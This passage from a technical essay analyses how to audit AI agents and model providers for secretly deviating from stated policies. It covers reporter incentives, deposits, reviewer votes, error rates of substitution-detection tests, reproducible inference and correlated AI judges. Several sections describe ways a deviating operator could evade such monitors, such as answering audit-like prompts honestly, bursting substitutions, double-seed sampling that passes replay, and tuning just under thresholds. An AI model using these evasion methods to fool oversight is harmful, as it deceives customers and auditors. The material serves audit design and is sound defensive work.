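Punishing every mistaken report discourages honest agents, whose reports an auditor most needs. Suppose an honest agent is right in 90% of its reports, and the verifier rejects all the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. Each report then has a 23.5% chance of rejection. Under Backfire, an agent that planned to file five reports would have a 74% chance of removal, so its safest choice would be never to report anyone.

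EscRepVote never removes an agent for reporting, but its penalties accumulate. A reporter who is right 95% of the time would have a reputation of 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Ye and Steinhardt prove that any constant rate of false reports eventually reduces a reporter's reputation to zero. They present this as protection against abuse, but it also silences careful reporters who stay active long enough. Their 15-round simulations were too short to show this effect.

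The problem is worse when few agents deviate. When half of all agents deviate, as in the experiment, the customer whose reports have a likelihood ratio of 20 is right 95% of the time. When 5% deviate, the same customer is right only 51% of the time. After ten reports, five of them correct, their EscRepVote reputation would be 0.13. An auditor should judge reporters against the accuracy a careful person could achieve in that market, and let old mistakes expire.

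Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a similar allowance for sellers. In their simulated marketplace, AI agents write product listings and the platform sees only customer complaints. Satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, so a penalty proportional to complaints also lowers honest sellers' ratings. Their penalty counts only complaints above a limit, set slightly higher than the rate honest sellers attract. The platform estimates that rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints. This protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints, but a competitor can still push one over the limit by filing enough false ones.

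### When a deposit stops false reports and when it silences true ones

Reputation has little effect on a competitor that wants to destroy one rival and doesn't expect to report anyone again. A deposit makes even a single false report costly. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses deposits to fight collusion among robots. A robot that reports its partners loses its deposit if the report fails. If the report succeeds, the robot gets its deposit back, along with the deposits its partners paid when they joined the system.

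Let *d* be the deposit, *b* what the reporter gains if the auditor upholds the report, and *p* the chance of that happening. Reporting is profitable when

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,d$$

Suppose a competitor would gain $230,000 from the shopping operator's exposure, half of the low estimate of the operator's lost reputation. For each report, the auditor draws a new log of 200 decisions and applies a threshold of 19. A false report against an honest operator then has a 0.58% chance of success, so a deposit of about $1,350 makes false reporting unprofitable. Lowering the threshold to 15 raises the chance to 7.8% and the required deposit to about $19,500.

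The deposit deters disinterested reporters before it deters those who profit from an accusation. Suppose a customer is 80% sure that the agent deviates. The audit misses 37% of deviating agents, so the customer's report has about a 50% chance of success. With a deposit of $1,350, the customer would lose $670 on average and gain nothing from exposing the agent. They would stay silent unless the auditor paid about $1,330 for a successful report. A competitor that was equally unsure would still report, because it would have about a 50% chance of gaining $230,000.

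The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping the deposit only when the new log clearly supports the operator. Suppose the reporter loses the deposit if the log has 10 or fewer sponsored recommendations and gets it back if the log has 11 to 18. The chance of 10 or fewer is 58% for an honest agent and less than 1% for a deviating one. The deposit needed to stop false reports rises to about $2,300, but the customer's average loss falls from $670 to about $280. A reporter who knows that the agent deviates would lose about $20 on average instead of $500.

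These deposits are too small if an investigation alone harms the operator, because a competitor that files a report then gains even when the report fails. The auditor has to raise the deposit by the amount of that gain, or keep the first stage of the investigation private and limit its burden on the operator.

The accused can also make a true report look false. In Liu and colleagues' system, a manager checks a report by watching whether the accused robots carry out their plan to collude. If they call it off, the report fails and the reporter loses the deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that the reporter would be paid from any collateral the robots had posted with each other, but this doesn't help if they posted none. A shopping operator could similarly return to its stated policy as soon as it heard of a complaint, so the auditor should secure the old logs before telling the operator about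 the report.

### Penalties for reviewers who disagree

Some systems ask several reviewers to vote and penalise those who vote against the majority. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose members run language models for pay, while randomly chosen members check the work by recomputing it. In its example, reviewers in the majority earn 6 units and dissenters lose 2. An operator earns 6 if the reviewers accept its work and loses 2 if they reject it.

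A rejected operator can pay 8 units for a second review by a larger group. If it wins, it gets the 8 back and earns the usual 6. If it loses, it is down 10 in total. With *p* as its chance of winning, an appeal is worthwhile when

$$6p-10(1-p)>-2$$

or when *p* is above one-half. If most members of the network are honest, an honest operator has a better than even chance of winning and a cheating one has a worse chance. The charge therefore discourages only cheating operators from appealing.

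Penalising dissent is reasonable in VeriLLM because honest reviewers nearly always get matching results. In tests, its comparison rejected only 1.9% of honest work. Auditors of a shopping agent would disagree much more often. If each drew a separate log from a deviating agent, 37% would find too few sponsored recommendations to accuse it, and would lose 2 units despite working carefully. They should pool their logs before voting.

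Rewarding agreement also tempts reviewers to guess what the majority will say. VeriLLM counters this by making reviewers reveal randomly chosen pieces of their calculations, which they can't produce without doing the work. A reviewer outvoted by a dishonest majority can submit a cryptographic proof of the error, but no such proof exists for a disputed rate of sponsored recommendations.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses votes for a less exact task, judging whether each step in a model's written reasoning is sound. A human reviewer earns 6 units for a correct vote. A wrong vote may lose them 8 units, and the probability of this rises from 20% to 50% as their reputation falls. Even at the worst reputation, a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time earns an average of 3 units per step. Old mistakes also affect a reviewer's reputation less over time, unlike in EscRepVote.

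Lazy reviewers benefit from this tolerance too. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would earn at least 3 to 4.5 units per step. They suggest planting steps with known errors to catch such reviewers. If 85% of the genuine steps are correct, about 18% of all steps would have to be planted errors for approving everything to earn less than honest work with a 30% error rate. A heavier fine for approving an obvious planted error would reduce the number needed.

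### Who should produce the logs

Often only the operator has the logs that could confirm a report. A customer may report seeing three sponsored recommendations in five comparisons, and that evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 7. But if an honest agent serves 20,000 customers a week with five comparisons each, about 23 of them will see at least three by chance. Such a report justifies a closer look but not an accusation. If the auditor required customers to prove their case from what they had seen, nearly every true report would fail.

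Making the operator prove its innocence would be no better, because replay can't clear an honest agent whose log looks suspicious by chance. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the decision-maker, and an auditor can separate them too. The reporter gives a reason to investigate, the operator produces the logs, and the auditor accuses only if the evidence in the logs reaches the threshold.

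The operator should commit to its logs before anyone complains. In VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, operators sign fingerprints of their intermediate results as they work, and a scheduler stores the results for reviewers, so an operator can't rewrite its record after an accusation. A marketplace could require operators to send sealed logs to a third party every day. Since an operator could still record false entries from the start, the auditor should check the logs against test comparisons it runs itself.

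Competitors might also file reports to get a rival's data, so only the auditor should receive the logs. TRUST goes further and shows each reviewer only some pieces of the model's reasoning, which makes it harder to reconstruct the whole.

The penalty for withholding logs must be at least as large as the amount a deviating operator expects to lose by producing them. With the earlier threshold of 19 and sanction of $418,000, that amount is about $262,000. If honest operators lose their logs in 1% of audits, a penalty of this size costs them about $2,600 per audit on average, slightly more than the $2,400 they already expect to lose through false accusations. Storing logs with a third party avoids most of this cost, because an honest operator's logs then survive a failure of its own systems.

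## Measuring an audit's error rates before using it to accuse

The error rates given so far for the shopping agent's audit are calculated from assumptions. They are right if an honest agent recommends the sponsor in exactly 5% of comparisons, the decisions are independent and the auditor labels each one correctly. Any of these conditions may not hold in a real audit. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should run the audit on agents whose behaviour it already knows and count the audit's mistakes.

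### Trying the audit on known agents

The auditor first needs agents that follow their stated policies. It can run some itself and watch operators run others. These agents should cover the hardware, software and settings that honest operators use, because differences in any of these can look like deviations from policy. Zhu and colleagues tried their test, which checks whether a provider serves the model it advertises, on three models running on a different graphics chip. At its 5% setting, the test flagged these honest models in 5.8% to 9.4% of trials. A rival test flagged one real provider every time, because the provider's software dropped the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

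The auditor should set the threshold on one group of honest agents and measure the false-accusation rate on another, since a threshold fitted to one set of logs partly reflects chance patterns in those logs. For shopping agents, both groups should include weeks when sponsors cut their prices. If a price cut raises an honest agent's rate to 8%, the chance of a false accusation at a threshold of 19 rises from 0.58% to 25%.

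To measure how often the audit misses deviations, the auditor plants agents that deviate from their stated policy by known amounts. The same threshold should catch 99% of agents that recommend the sponsor 15% of the time, but it misses most of those that do so 7% of the time. An auditor that planted only agents with the larger deviation would wrongly conclude that its audit almost never misses deviations.

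### How many honest trials a claimed rate needs

An audit with a false-accusation rate of *r* gets through *n* independent honest trials without a false alarm with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit raises no false alarms in 300 trials, the strongest claim this supports is that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. The table gives the highest plausible rate for other results.

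| False alarms | 100 honest trials | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.77% | 0.26% |

Even a good audit can easily raise a false alarm during testing. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.58%, there is an 83% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 trials, and the auditor would typically need about 2,000 trials to support the claim that the rate is below 1%. Measuring the rate of missed deviations takes fewer trials because misses are more common. About 360 planted deviations are enough to measure a 37% miss rate to within five percentage points.

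The number of operators matters as well as the number of trials. If ten operators supply 30 logs each, the auditor has 300 trials but has seen only ten ways of running an agent.

These limits also restrict how strong the evidence from a flag can be. An audit can't flag more than 100% of deviating agents, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is at most one divided by the false-accusation rate. An auditor relying on 300 clean trials can't claim a ratio above about 100, which the earlier ladder required for suspension. Exposure required a ratio of 1,000, which would take 3,000 clean trials.

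### Checking which model a provider serves

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an audit catches providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The audit sends 200 ordinary prompts and scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. After adjusting for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, it counts the answers that remain very surprising.

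To set the threshold, the researchers ran the advertised model themselves in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, varying settings such as temperature, numerical precision and penalties for repeating words. For each configuration, they found the number of very surprising answers that no more than 5% of honest audits exceeded, and they used the highest of these numbers as the threshold. It allowed between 5 and 8 very surprising answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

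They then tried the audit on 26 endpoints, each a provider's connection to one model. Seventeen served a Qwen model and nine served a Gemma model. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at every endpoint. The detection rates in the table are for a provider that answers 10% of requests with a closely related model. The last two columns are calculated from the others, using a 5% base rate.

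| Model and answer length | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% | 9 | 33% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% | 350 | 95% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% | 300 | 94% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% | 14 | 43% |

The threshold depended heavily on which configurations the researchers included. Leaving out the repetition penalties raised the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint from 3.5% to 26.9%. But allowing for more honest variation makes deviations harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues gave their version of Zhu and colleagues' test the same range of configurations, it caught none of the 10% substitutions on short answers.

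Detection also varied with the size of the deviation. On short Qwen answers, the audit caught 9% of providers that substituted 5% of answers and 73% of those that substituted 25%. Doubling the number of prompts to 400 raised detection of a 10% substitution from 33% to 62%. But when the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served by its developer and giving long answers, the audit caught at most 7% of cases with any number of prompts tested.

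The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look. Mei and colleagues simulated 4,000 audits per endpoint, but drew them all from answers to 1,000 prompts, enough for only five audits with no prompts in common. None of the 26 endpoints had a false-alarm rate above the 10% limit, but by the same calculation as before, it is plausible that 11% of honest endpoints would. The researchers also relied on the providers' own descriptions and a short test to infer that these endpoints were honest.

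### Whether a flag justifies a sanction

On the earlier ladder, a flag on short Qwen or long Gemma answers is strong enough for a private query but not for extra audits. The other two results would be strong enough for suspension only if the next honest provider's false-alarm rate were also around 0.3%, and tests on 17 and 9 endpoints can't establish that. A query and further investigation would be reasonable for those two results. None of the four results justifies exposure.

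Repeating the audit may not make the case stronger. If an honest provider's settings cause a false alarm, they will cause it again on new prompts. One provider openly added its own instructions to every request, and the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. Ten more audits would have produced mostly flags, but asking the provider privately would have revealed the explanation at once.

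One honest provider's false-alarm rate can also be much higher than the average. On long Gemma answers, the nine honest endpoints had an average false-alarm rate of 0.9%, but eight were at 0.7% or below and one was at 6.9%. If an auditor checked that last endpoint every month, its provider would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The auditor should publish the highest rate alongside the average.

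### Leaving hard cases undecided

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS that can end without a verdict. It asks a model for random digits or coin tosses. Language models are bad at producing random answers, and each is biased in its own way, so the answers can help identify the model. Before contacting the suspect, the auditor collects answers from the advertised model and likely substitutes, and calculates how many queries the audit needs. If two models' answers are too similar, IRIS marks the pair as indeterminate.

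Seventeen commercial models gave 272 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute, and IRIS marked 54 of them as indeterminate. In the other 218, using 80 queries, it detected an average of 85% of cases in which the substitute gave 30% of the answers. It detected at least 95% of cases in 64% of those pairings, or 51% of all 272. An auditor should publish both percentages, because an "indeterminate" verdict leaves users of a deviating agent no better off than a mistaken clearance does.

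The false alarm rate averaged 1.7% but reached 55.7% for one pairing. Zhang and colleagues traced the worst cases to pairings where a small sample of honest answers had contained nothing suspicious. The test then assumed that honest answers were never suspicious, so it treated a few suspicious answers as strong evidence. Replacing the zero rate with a cautious upper limit, like those in the table of honest trials, cut the average false alarm rate to 0.65% and the maximum to 39%, but it also reduced detection from 85% to 78%.

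The planned detection rates were too optimistic as well. In another experiment, the researchers calculated how many queries would catch 90% of such substitutions. The audits caught only 73% on average, and the rate reached 90% for just 18% of pairings, because each calculation relied on about 33 answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an e-value test. When a substitute gave 30% of the answers, the test stopped after an average of about 28 queries for a model of another size from the same family and 68 for a less similar model. It caught more than 99% of both and flagged 0.45% of honest providers. In the hard case, where the provider used the advertised model at a different temperature, the test flagged fewer than 1% within 200 queries. IRIS doesn't count a change of temperature as a breach, so the test was right not to flag these cases. If the provider had promised a particular temperature,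 they would be missed deviations.

Planted deviations should also resemble what a dishonest operator would do. When a substitute answered in bursts of about 16 requests instead of at random, detection in one pairing fell from 100% to 77%. A provider could also recognise the audit's unusual requests for random digits and answer only those honestly. A simple text filter recognised all 13 plainly worded requests it was tested on.

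### Making a mismatch close to proof

An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty if the model's output is exactly reproducible. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that fixes the chip type, the software versions, the random seed and the order in which the chip adds numbers. Anyone with the same setup can rerun a request and compare the two outputs byte by byte. In 10,000 runs on two machines, every output matched, and these controls slowed the model by about 2%.

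Finding no mismatches in 10,000 runs supports the estimate that honest runs mismatch less than 0.03% of the time. If a substitute nearly always changes the output, a mismatch has a likelihood ratio above 3,000, which is enough to justify exposure on the earlier ladder. But two machines are a small sample, and faulty memory caused mismatches during testing until the researchers switched on error correction. An auditor should therefore repeat a failed comparison on other machines before exposing anyone.

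Outputs from two generations of Nvidia chip never matched, so each chip type needs its own group of checkers. The checkers rerun disputed requests inside secure hardware to protect customers' data, then vote on whether to confirm the output. The company running the model loses its deposit unless at least two-thirds of them confirm it, so slightly more than a third could lie and make an honest company lose its deposit. The design assumes that at least two-thirds of the checkers, weighted by their deposits, are honest.

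Alves and colleagues acknowledge that the service still relies on some Nvidia software that outsiders can't inspect. It also doesn't yet record calls to outside tools, which a shopping agent needs to look up prices.

A perfect match also doesn't show that an agent followed its stated policy. Suppose the shopping operator runs every comparison with two different seeds and keeps a sponsored answer if either run gives one. An agent with an honest rate of 5% would then recommend the sponsor 9.75% of the time, and every logged run would replay perfectly. The operator can do this because EigenAI lets the customer who sends a request choose the seed. Preventing it would require someone else to help choose the seed, as in *CSAR*'s joint coin toss, and the auditor would still have to count the recommendations.

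### When three AI judges count for little more than one

An auditor may ask several AI models to read a log and accuse the operator if they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they make different mistakes. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions.

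When the same model was asked repeatedly, its errors had a median correlation of 1.00, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means complete dependence. Taking the majority of three votes barely improved the results. Errors from models in different families had an average correlation of about 0.6.

Suppose each judge accuses 80% of deviating agents and 20% of honest ones, so one accusation has a likelihood ratio of 4. The table applies Li and Hai's basic model to three such judges, again with a 5% base rate.

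| Correlation of errors | Likelihood ratio if all three accuse | Probability of deviation | Error rate of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 77% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 34% | 17% |
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 20% |

If the auditor asks one model three times, three accusations are about as much evidence as one. Accusations from three different models are stronger evidence, but an auditor who assumed the models were independent would think the agent had probably deviated when it probably hadn't.

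Adding more judges helps only up to a point. For judges with accuracy *p* and error correlation *ρ*, the error rate of an unlimited majority vote is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, this is 14%, so any number of these judges would do worse than three independent ones.

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. Li and Hai give an example with nine judges whose errors coincide more on bad cases than on good ones. Approval by all nine is then weaker evidence that a case is good than approval by only eight, because all nine may have made the same mistake. Likewise, if every judge misreads an unusual but honest log in the same way, all of them will accuse the operator.

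Choosing judge models from different companies may not reduce the errors they share. After allowing for ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases than other models did. The auditor should measure how correlated the judges' errors are on logs with known answers, and have a person check some of the cases on which every judge agrees.

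### Signs of a badly set threshold

Once the audit is in use, successful appeals are the most direct sign that the threshold is wrong. At a threshold of 19 and a 5% base rate, about 15% of accused operators should be honest. If many more than that can explain their logs, then probably either the false-accusation rate is higher or deviation is rarer than the auditor thinks.

Passing a second audit does not prove that the first was wrong. A deviating agent has a 37% chance of passing on a new log of 200 decisions, so about 46% of accused operators would pass a second audit even if the threshold were right. The auditor should judge appeals on both logs together, or on a much longer log.

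Accusations may also cluster on one type of hardware or one setting. On long Gemma answers, Mei and colleagues' audit flagged, on average, 28% of the time for providers that had compressed the model to four bits per number, compared with 0.9% for the nine ordinary endpoints. Some of these providers also ignored requests to change the temperature, so compression may not be the only cause. Before accusing any of them, the auditor has to check whether the stated policy allows such compression. If it does, the threshold is unfair to these providers. If they promised full precision, the audit may have found a common breach.

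Many scores just below the threshold are another warning. With a 5% base rate, about 48 of every 1,000 shopping operators should have 16 to 18 sponsored recommendations. If 150 do and the number of operators drops sharply at 19, operators are probably adjusting their agents to pass. If the number falls gradually, many agents more likely have a true rate of 7% or 8%, either because operators are deviating slightly or because honest conditions have changed. The auditor can test the first explanation by taking logs at times operators don't expect, and the second by looking at sponsors' prices.

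A sudden rise in accusations after a software update suggests that the audit is detecting the update. A change as small as the missing space in the provider test could cause such a rise. The auditor should repeat the honest trials and planted deviations whenever the agent's model, the software that runs it or the model that labels its answers changes. Until the new results are in, the auditor should make only private queries. Published error rates should come with the versions they apply to, the number of trials and operators they are based on, and their uncertainty.
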